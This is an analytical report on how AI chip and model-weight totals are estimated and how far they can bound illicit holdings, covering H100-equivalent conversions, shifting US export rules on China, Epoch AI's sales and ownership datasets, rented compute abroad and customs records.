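# Counting AI chips and model weights: total stock and illicit holdings

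## What a total says and what makes a holding illicit

AI chips are processors that do the enormous amount of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. They mostly sit in data centres, thousands to a building. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firm Huawei design others. Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers, stored in files, that make the model work. Somebody has to manufacture, ship and plug in each chip, and it can only be in one place at a time, whereas someone can copy weights and leave the original where it was.

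Governments, researchers and newspapers count both AI chips and model weights. They count chips mainly because of American export policy. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the country's export controls, began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says that models trained on these chips can help to design weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants them in order to overtake the United States militarily. A government that restricts sales wants to know whether the restrictions work. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that without a credible count of China's chips, any judgement of the controls is based on hunches.

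There is demand for totals. A total is the quantity that exists or that somebody has recorded. How much of it people hold unlawfully and how much of it is dangerous are separate questions.

### Stock, flow and the unit of count

A stock is the quantity that exists or that someone holds on a given date. A flow is the quantity sold, shipped or added during a period. Most published chip totals are stocks calculated from flows. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research institute that tracks AI trends, adds up quarterly sales drawn from company accounts, analysts and press reports.

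The sum differs from the number of chips in use because Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, which can be some time before anyone switches them on, and does not subtract chips that owners retire. It expects retirements to make little difference, since sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments would make up most of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. That is a good argument for the world as a whole, but a weaker one for a country whose supply has been interrupted, because older chips make up more of its stock. ChinaTalk acknowledges that its own figure for China ignores chips that have burnt out.

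Then there is the unit. Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little, and analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion is:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so Epoch AI counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e.

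The H20 shows the same conversion in reverse. Nvidia designed this chip for China, reducing its speed to comply with the US export limits of the time. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China lawfully bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and its restriction in April 2025. At about $12,000 each, that is roughly 1.5 million chips. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's rated speed, so 1.5 million H20s equal about 225,000 H100e. ChinaTalk, using unrounded figures, gets 1,495,352 chips and 223,658 H100e, which Epoch AI rounds to around 220,000 H100e.

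Each of these figures is a fair description of the same purchases, but they give very different impressions of their size. ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese buyers had earlier acquired 116,423 H800s, each of which counts as one H100. The H20 purchases were almost 13 times larger by number of chips, but not quite twice as large by computing capacity.

H100e is biased too, because it measures rated arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, software and the links between chips. The H20 has unusually fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference (running a finished model), and according to ChinaTalk it arguably beats the H100 there. The 220,000 figure is therefore probably the right one for judging training capacity, but it is too low for estimating how many users China's AI services can handle.

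### Chip, holder, place and date

A holding is illicit here if it breaches a law or a licence, or lacks the owner's consent. For chips, the law is nearly always American export law, under which whether a holding is illicit depends on the combination of model, holder, place and date. BIS has changed which combinations are restricted several times.

Before October 2022 a Chinese company could buy Nvidia's A100, then a leading AI chip, without a licence, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 198,000 went to Chinese buyers. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed roughly as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. Selling them in China was lawful for about a year.

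BIS closed that route in October 2023 with a rule that took effect on 17 November. The new limits covered the A800 and H800 and applied to many more destinations. The rule also made licensing depend on who held the chips, wherever the data centre was. It required a licence for any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Some exporters later doubted whether this requirement was still in force, and BIS confirmed that it was in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

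The H20 complied with the 2023 limits and sold freely until April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for it too. Lim (2025), in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*, reported Nvidia's disclosure that it could no longer export the chip to Chinese customers. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the H20.

President Trump then loosened the controls, announcing on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January 2026. For chips up to about the H200's level, BIS moved from presuming refusal to deciding case by case. The conditions include testing by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments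 to China at half the volume sold to customers in the United States. This change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chip for a subsidiary in another country, BIS still presumes refusal.

Few of these chips seem to have gone into service. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia had stopped shipping them by November 2026, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. A count of advanced Nvidia chips "in China" that month could therefore have included all 600,000, even though none was smuggled if they left the United States under licence.

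The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has applied since 19 November 2026. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters previously needed licences for about 40 countries and for companies anywhere with a parent from China or another D:5 country. The rule extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (when lawfully sold chips are redirected to buyers who are not allowed to have them). American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

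The rule also covers renting. Chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with D:5 or Macau parents more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals the full capacity of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Computing power that serves only commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, does not count towards it. A chip already installed abroad can come to need a licence if its owner starts renting it to different customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served such companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

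The table applies these rules to some invented deliveries. It assumes an ordinary commercial buyer that rents no computing power to Chinese companies.

| Chip | Buyer | Place | Delivery | Under US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Chinese company | Shanghai | June 2023 | No licence needed |
| H800 | Chinese company | Shanghai | June 2024 | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| H20 | Chinese company | Shanghai | March 2025 | No licence needed |
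| H20 | Chinese company | Shanghai | May 2025 | Licence needed |
| H200 | Chinese company | Shanghai | March 2026 | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| H200 | Chinese company's subsidiary | Malaysia | March 2026 | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| H200 | Malaysian company | Malaysia | March 2026 | No licence requirement enforced |
| H200 | Malaysian company | Malaysia | December 2026 | Licence needed |
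| H200 | American company | Malaysia | December 2026 | No licence needed if the exporter reports |

A published total usually gives the chip model and sometimes the country. It seldom gives the owner's parent company or the delivery date, which are both needed to place a chip in the right row.

Lawyers can disagree even when all four facts are known. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already covered some renting. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the agency reads the rule's words "for an entity" to include chips exported to a data centre abroad where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the 2023 text did not expressly extend to rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also quotes past BIS advice that supplying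 computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the supplier ships nothing to the user. That advice makes the agency's reading look strained, at least as a guide to what data centres could have known at the time.

The dispute affects a lot of computing power. ChinaTalk estimates, very roughly, that Chinese companies have remote access to a million H100e outside China. Renting it was lawful under the older advice, but under the agency's current reading some of it has been in breach since 2023. Applying that reading would sharply increase the illicit total, even though no chips had moved.

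Whether a holding is illicit also depends on whose law applies. American rules restrict transfers within a country as well as exports to it, but Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so a dealer in Shenzhen can openly offer smuggled H100s without breaking Chinese law.

### When a copy of model weights is illicit

Whether a copy of model weights is illicit depends mostly on whether the owner agreed to it and on what terms. Someone who copies a developer's unpublished weights from its servers without permission holds stolen property, and so does anyone who knowingly takes a copy from the thief. Breach of licence is milder, because the holder obtained the file properly but then broke the terms. For example, Meta's licence for its Llama models requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask for separate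 permission. Such a company would breach the licence by using the model without that permission, even though its file is identical to everyone else's.

Many developers publish weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. One such model may have a million copies, all of them lawful. Large counts of stored weights consist mainly of these files, so the number of copies in circulation is a poor guide to theft. Flow also predicts stock less well for weights than for chips, because one unrecorded download can be copied any number of times, while a country's chip stock grows only when someone makes or ships more chips.

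STR Trade's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a licence requirement that BIS created in January 2025 for the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The requirement was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. The November 2026 rule removed the requirement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The regulations therefore no longer support describing a list of models above 10^26 operations as a list of export-controlled models, although their text would have done so for nearly two years.

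### Illicit, unaccounted for, dangerous

Chips are unaccounted for when they appear in one record but not in another, and nobody has established why. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's own check of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving a gap of about 50,000. American authorities suspect diversion to China and have opened a criminal investigation, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chips can also be missing from a check because they are in a warehouse, on a ship or at a site that nobody visited. Epoch AI's smuggling model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips were diverted.

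Danger is separate from illicitness. A model is dangerous if it has a capability that could cause serious harm, whoever holds it and however they got it. Chips are dangerous only indirectly, when there are enough of them to train or run such a model. The two upper cases in the grid below are invented.

| | Lawful holding | Illicit holding |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | A developer's own copy of a model that can break into hospital networks unaided | A thief's copy of the same file |
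| **Not dangerous** | A small translation model, downloaded under its developer's terms | Six A100s that a college student reportedly smuggled into China |

The same file appears twice in the upper row. Theft gives it to someone with no reason to keep safeguards around it, which is bad, but the capability existed before the theft. If the developer published the weights, every copy made under the licence would be lawful, and the danger would probably grow. The student's six chips, which together have about the computing power of two H100s, are a clear breach of American export law but far too few to train a leading model. They belong in a count of smuggled chips, but anyone using that count as a count of threats would wrongly include them.

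### What a total can and cannot bound

If a count covers every chip, the number held illicitly lies somewhere between zero and the total. The total is therefore only an upper limit, and the main error in reading these figures is to treat it as an estimate of illicit holdings. Estimating those holdings also requires the illicit share, which has to be based on evidence other than the total.

If a country has 1,000 chips of a model that now needs a licence, the total alone is consistent with any number of them being illicit, from none to all 1,000. A newspaper that reports "1,000 banned chips" in effect assumes that all of them are illicit, much as some commentators did with the Nvidia chips attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

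Suppose invoices and serial numbers match 700 of the 1,000 chips to purchases made before the licence requirement began, and the named buyers still have them. Licences cover another 200, so at most 100 can be illicit. The police then trace 40 of those, all in one warehouse, to smugglers, and nobody can explain the other 60. The illicit part is therefore between 40 and 100 chips, or 4% to 10% of the fleet. If 500 more chips arrive the next year, all under licence, the total grows by half, but the illicit part is still between 40 and 100.

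Inspectors without any paperwork could draw 100 chips at random and investigate each one. If 5 turned out to be illicit, the best estimate of the number of illicit chips in the fleet would be 50, with a wide 95% range of very roughly 20 to 110. This estimate depends on the draw being random. If the inspectors had gone only to the warehouse, they would have found that 40 of its 50 chips were illicit, a rate of 80%. Applying that rate to the whole country would give 800 smuggled chips, when the documents leave room for at most 100.

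A total sets an upper limit on illicit holdings only if it includes the illicit chips. Worldwide sales figures include diverted chips, because diversion begins with a lawful sale. A tally of licensed imports leaves them out, so the number of illicit chips could be larger than the tally.

Some totals already contain a guess about smuggling. ChinaTalk adds separate estimates for lawful foreign purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing power rented abroad to get a total of 2.8 million H100e for China. Smuggled chips, which the analyst estimated from press reports and a simulation, make up about a sixth of that total, so the total is not independent evidence for their share. Epoch AI likewise estimates smuggling through 2025 from indictments and reporting on dealers, which gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and only afterwards compares that range with China's total.

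## Chip totals built from sales and company accounts

Nvidia does not publish its quarterly chip shipments, but as a listed company it has to publish its revenue, and dividing revenue by price gives a number of chips. Epoch AI uses this calculation for Nvidia and adapts it for other sellers. Epoch AI also uses the results in its datasets on who owns and who uses AI chips, so an error in the sales figures carries over into those datasets.

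### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports revenue for a Data Center division, which sells AI chips along with the switches and cables that connect them. Epoch AI counts only the "compute" part of that revenue, recently 80% to 85% of the total, and assumes that 1% to 5% of compute revenue comes from software and cloud services. In fiscal 2026, the year to 25 January 2026, the division's revenue was $194 billion, of which more than $31 billion came from networking, according to Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026). Dividing the whole $194 billion by the price of a chip would therefore overstate the number of chips by nearly a fifth.

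The next step is to split the compute revenue by chip model. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives comment on the mix when they present results. For the quarter ending in April 2025, for example, they said Blackwell, then the newest generation, made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Epoch AI estimates the split from such remarks. It combines the H100 and the H200, the main chips of the older Hopper generation, because Nvidia never reports them separately. It also treats sales of the L40, a weaker data-centre chip, as zero because there is little information about them.

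Prices are harder to determine because Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips and large customers negotiate. Epoch AI uses press reports and analysts' estimates to produce a price range for each year. Quoted prices also differ in whether they include the server around the chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2023 that an H100 cost about $24,000 by itself and about $34,000 with its share of the server. Nvidia does not earn the full price of most servers, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble them.

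A simplified version of the calculation for fiscal 2025 (late January 2024 to late January 2025) looks like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's compute revenue | $102.3 billion |
| Subtract about 3% for software and cloud services | $99.2 billion |
| Subtract about 13% for H20s, the chip made for China | $86.3 billion |
| Subtract about $11 billion for the first Blackwell chips | $75.3 billion |
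| Divide by $28,200, the central price for an H100 or H200 | 2.67 million chips |

Epoch AI's full model, which uses ranges instead of single values, also gives 2.67 million for calendar year 2024. The inputs are too uncertain to expect so close a match. The price range for that year is $25,000 to $32,000, so the same $75.3 billion could buy between 2.4 million and 3.0 million chips.

The evidence is thinner for other companies. Google does not disclose how many of its own chips, called TPUs, it acquires, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a price based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on one company disclosure for Amazon and on other analysts' figures for Huawei. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia figures and least confident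 in those for Amazon.

Nvidia's figures may become less useful for counting chips, however. In the spring of 2026 Nvidia began to divide its Data Center revenue by type of customer, separating the big public clouds and internet companies from everybody else. That quarter it also reported the old split between compute ($60.4 billion) and networking ($14.8 billion). If it drops the old split, outsiders will have to guess how much of the revenue is for chips, at a time when networking is growing faster than compute.

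### Checking the model against Nvidia's own numbers

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion through October, excluding China, or an average of $25,000 each. Outsiders rarely get such figures to check their estimates against.

Epoch AI's allocation of revenue gives a different total for the same chips, about $126 billion. At Huang's average price of $25,000, that would mean 5 million chips, too many to round to his count of 4 million. At $30,000 it would mean 4.2 million, which fits his count but not his average price. The discrepancy may arise because Huang rounded the revenue heavily, because some of the $126 billion was for server parts or L40s, or because Epoch AI assigned too little revenue to other generations. Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million chips.

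That is close to 4 million, but it isn't a fully independent check, because Epoch AI raised the model's Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure.

Blackwell is probably the fairer test, since Epoch AI reports no such adjustment to its Blackwell prices. The model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025 (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 of the later B300s). Nvidia's figure is 3 million, so the model is about 15% too low, a shortfall of more than a million H100e at roughly 2.5 H100e per chip. Epoch AI suspects that it set the Blackwell price too high, that customers bought more of the cheaper versions than it assumed, or that it credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. It has not resolved the difference. That seems reasonable for a model of the whole market, but an error of this size could matter when someone uses the model to look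 for a small number of chips.

Huang said 6 million because he counted dies, which are single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Each Blackwell chip consists of two dies joined in one package. Customers buy and install the package, and its published speed and price are for both dies together, so Epoch AI halved his number to 3 million.

Without that correction, Blackwell would appear to have outsold Hopper by 6 million chips to 4 million, although Nvidia had shipped fewer Blackwells than Hoppers. At 2.5 H100e each, 6 million Blackwells would convert to 15 million H100e, which is twice the true amount and three-quarters of all the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

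### Chips sold and chips running

That industry total was about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six.

The lag makes a large difference because sales are growing so fast. About 4 million of the 20 million H100e were sold in the last three months of 2025. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install chips, and later that year that it took weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, before a company like CoreWeave receives them, which lengthens the lag further. The total excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold.

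Chips also break or become too slow to be worth their electricity. Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years, but the total still includes retired chips. Its data allow a rough test of how much this matters. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold around 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023. Each counts as a little under a third of an H100, which makes about 280,000 H100e in all. If every one of them had been retired by the end of 2025, the world total would have been only 1.4% too high. A plain count of chips would have overstated the stock by a larger percentage, because the old chips are numerous but slow.

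Published growth rates can refer to either the stock of computing power or the flow, which is the amount the industry sells each quarter. The stock roughly tripled during 2025. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

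If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13 million of that was new. As a rough projection, 2.5 times as much would be added in 2026, or about 33 million, bringing the stock to a little over 50 million by the end of the year. Single suppliers now add amounts that would have been a noticeable share of the world total not long ago. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU deliveries at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That was double the previous quarter's total, though the number of chips rose by only about 65%; the rest of the increase came from newer, faster chips.

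### Buyers, owners, hosts and users

A different company can fill each of these roles for the same chip. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a server assembler in Taiwan. The assembler delivers the finished server to an American cloud company, which owns it and houses it in a building run by a Malaysian developer. An AI lab in a fourth country rents the computing power. Nvidia's accounts record only the sale to the assembler.

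Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns such a chip to the cloud company. It uses "owner" informally, because a data-centre developer or outside investors may legally own part of the hardware. It does not record where the chip is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had the most, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the total, mainly in its own TPUs.

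Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. This figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is also based on the owner's nationality, so it is not directly comparable with estimates from customs records, which are based on location and put China's share at about 10%.

On 30 April 2026, a few weeks after publishing these shares, Epoch AI added an estimate of smuggled chips to the dataset. Anyone comparing versions from before and after that date could mistake the addition for a sudden rise in smuggling.

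Use is different again. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading labs had for research, training and running their models in December 2025:

| Lab | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
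| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI is near the bottom of any list of chip owners but at the top of this list of chip users. Google DeepMind used perhaps a third of the chips Google owned, since Google also rents chips to customers and uses them for things like search and advertising. Ranking labs by their parent companies' chips would put Google DeepMind far ahead of OpenAI, but the estimates of use don't show which lab used more.

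The estimates of chip use are based mostly on electricity. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI divides this capacity among the chip models Nvidia was selling in the period, works out how many of each it could power, and converts the result to H100e. This gives 1.74 million H100e, close to the 1.64 million calculated from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the estimates are about 506,000 and 384,000. Anthropic's figure depends heavily on a capacity estimate that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors, so Epoch AI widens the interval.

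After the sale, the company using the chips can also change while the owner stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for itself. The chips kept the same owner and location, but all of their capacity went to a competitor.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also use chips located in other countries, which bears directly on export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent, a Chinese company, access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Much of the new capacity in that region will serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years.

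A Chinese company would have needed a licence to buy those B200s, but in May 2026 renting them was generally regarded as lawful. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that month that such arrangements were neither clandestine nor illicit under the law of the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security disputes this for some earlier cases, and its November 2026 rule requires licences for chips in data centres that rent out more than a modest amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Tencent's 15,000 chips come to roughly 35,000 H100e, more than 40 times the new limit if they are all in one data centre, so the deal could need a licence by the following winter.

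Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100e, and the two ends come from quite different calculations.

For the upper end, King starts with the 20 million H100e that the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million. King then subtracts what the American frontier labs use, which leaves about 11 million, and lowers this to 9 million after examining the smaller owners more closely. This is the most that Chinese companies could rent, assuming no other customer rents any of it. The lower end is the total capacity that journalists have reported for particular Chinese customers.

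King thinks the real figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate, and ChinaTalk's rough estimate of a million broadly supports this. The low end seems to me the better guide, though unreported deals could put the real figure well above it.

The 670,000 figure, a low estimate of mostly lawful renting outside China, is easy to confuse with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China. The two are close by coincidence.

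Rented chips can also be counted twice. A B200 that Tencent rents in Japan already appears in the ownership data under its Japanese owner. Adding it to China's total makes sense for estimating how much computing power Chinese companies can use, but comparing that total with everything foreign companies own would count the chip on both sides.

### The "Other" category

Epoch AI's ownership data has a remainder called "Other", for chips whose owners it does not name. This remainder is not a reliable place to look for hidden chips, as a correction from April 2026 shows.

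The analyst calculates "Other" by subtracting the named owners' chips from Nvidia's total sales. Suppose Nvidia has sold 100 chips and the named owners have 70 of them, including 10 at Oracle. "Other" should be 30. If the analyst forgets to subtract Oracle's 10, "Other" becomes 40, and all the holdings add up to 110 chips instead of 100.

On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had inflated both the "Other" category and the overall total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5% of the total. The error was about 1.5 times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China through 2025. Anyone who had interpreted "Other" as secret stockpiles in early April would have counted around 1 million H100e that did not exist.

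Even if the remainder is correct, it belongs largely to ordinary customers, such as smaller cloud companies, businesses and governments. Nvidia reports more than $30 billion in sales to national AI projects alone in fiscal 2026. The remainder probably includes smuggled chips too, because smugglers' front companies buy servers much as other small customers do, but the number of smuggled chips can't be inferred from its size. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the combined share of the named owners is wrong by five percentage points, "Other" changes by 650,000 H100e, about as much as the whole smuggling estimate.

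### Revenue by country

Nvidia's accounts also divide revenue by country, and the figure for Singapore has drawn particular suspicion because smugglers have used companies there. For years Nvidia assigned each sale to the place where it billed the customer. Multinational companies often pay for equipment through one regional office and have it delivered elsewhere, so revenue billed to Singapore can be far larger than the value of the chips that arrive there.

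In a hypothetical case, a cloud company's Singapore office pays $1 billion for chips at $30,000 each, and 90% of them ship directly to Texas and the rest to Singapore. A reader who mistakes the billing figure for a delivery figure would expect about 33,000 chips in Singapore, find room for only 3,300 in the country's data centres, and report 30,000 missing, when those chips had gone to the Texas address on the invoices.

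The gap also does not rule out smuggling. A front company can be billed in Singapore and send its chips on to China, and the national figure combines its purchases with legitimate ones. Identifying those purchases takes delivery records or an inspection.

Nvidia changed the method in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and now assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Singapore's figure can therefore change sharply from one report to the next without any change in where chips go. The direct customer may also be a server assembler, so chips that an American assembler sells on to a front company in Singapore now count as American revenue. Revenue is also concentrated among a few customers. One accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, so the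 location of a single head office can determine which country is credited with more than $47 billion.

Company accounts are much better evidence of lawful sales to China, because Nvidia reports what it earns under its export licences. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for fiscal 2026, the licences it received in August 2025 brought in about $60 million from H20s, which equals about 5,000 chips at $12,000 each. By February 2026 it had earned nothing from H200s under licence. Any H200s running in mainland China then had therefore almost certainly arrived without a licence, and a reliable sighting of even a few hundred would have been better evidence of smuggling than any of the world totals.

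## Trade and procurement records

Nvidia's accounts show which customers paid, but not where their chips ended up. Trade data are better evidence of where chips went, because customs offices record goods as they cross borders. Universities and government bodies announce what they want to buy and who won the contract, and these procurement records identify some of the final users.

### What customs offices record

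Traders declare the contents, value, origin and destination of each shipment to customs offices, which publish monthly totals. Traders describe the goods with a code from the Harmonized System, an international list of products that has no separate code for AI chips.

Analysts have to use broader codes instead. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses one for processors and controllers and another for a group of computers that includes servers. World imports under the processor code came to $304 billion in 2023, about three times Nvidia's compute revenue the following year, because the code also covers processors for products such as phones and cars. Hong Kong took 20.2% of these imports and the United States, where most AI chips go, only 4.9%. Ranking countries by "chip imports" is a poor guide to who has AI chips, because Hong Kong is a trading hub for ordinary electronics and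 many AI chips enter the United States inside servers, under a different code.

Server codes identify AI hardware more closely but still cover very different goods. Taiwan's public trade statistics give no more detail than heading 8471, which according to Tom's Hardware includes both inexpensive notebooks and Nvidia's most expensive AI servers. An analyst can distinguish them in records of single shipments, but not in a monthly national total, by dividing the declared value by the number of units. A value of $700 each suggests laptops, and $300,000 each suggests AI servers.

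Trade records can also obscure a server's final destination and count it more than once. Importers normally name the country where the goods were made, while exporters name the last destination they know of. A Taiwanese exporter can truthfully write "Malaysia" on the form if it doesn't know that the buyer plans to send the server on to China. When the server is re-exported, it enters the statistics again. A $300,000 server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia, Hong Kong and then Shenzhen can add $900,000 to recorded exports. World Trade Atlas' *The hardware behind AI does not have one center* puts exports of integrated circuits and data-processing machines at $1.55 trillion in 2024, and says it has not removed re-exports from such figures.

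The country of shipment also doesn't show which company supplied the goods. China's imports of chipmaking machines from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025, to $3.4 billion, while its direct imports from the United States fell by over a third to about $2 billion, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. American companies remained vital suppliers despite the fall in direct imports.

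### Why China has both 5% and 10% of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI published its AI Chip Imports explorer on 27 October 2026. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, because customs records miss Huawei chips made and installed in China. From these data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

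Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, relays some of the data, which run to June 2026. The American share was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but under 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China was about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

In April, Epoch AI's ownership data had put Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that China's share doubled in six months.

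| | Chip owners data, April 2026 | Chip imports explorer, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts a chip as Chinese if | a Chinese company owns it | it is in China |
| Period | chips sold up to the end of 2025 | chips supplied from 2022 to June 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | left out | included if the customs records captured them |
| China's share | just over 5% | about 10% |

Two of these differences probably do little to explain why the later figure is higher. Chinese companies own some chips in other countries, and these count as Chinese only in the ownership data, so the ownership figure should be larger. The extra six months probably didn't raise China's share either, because the United States was taking a record share of new supply.

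Smuggled chips matter more. The April world total of 20 million H100e already included them, but China's share did not. Assigning Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to China would raise its share from just over 5% to a little over 8%, or to about 6.5% at the low end of the estimate and about 13% at the high end. The two datasets are therefore compatible, but they don't agree closely enough to confirm the smuggling estimate.

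The 10% includes Huawei's chips and the A100s and H20s that Chinese companies bought lawfully, so it is not a measure of illicit chips either. It also understates what Chinese companies can use, because a chip that a Chinese lab rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up roughly a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026.

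### Taiwan's server exports to Malaysia

Malaysia has been building data centres very quickly, and smugglers also use it as a route to China. Both bring servers into the country, so they look the same in import statistics.

In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia, 366% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives a higher figure for the same month, $2.4 billion. April set a record of $2.74 billion, bringing the total for the first four months to $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

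News reports called these goods "GPUs", the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI. The Taiwanese heading alone is too broad to support that label, but the size of the jump makes it a reasonable guess. $1.87 billion would buy about 2.7 million laptops at $700 each, which is implausible for one month in a country of Malaysia's size, or about 6,200 AI servers at $300,000 each.

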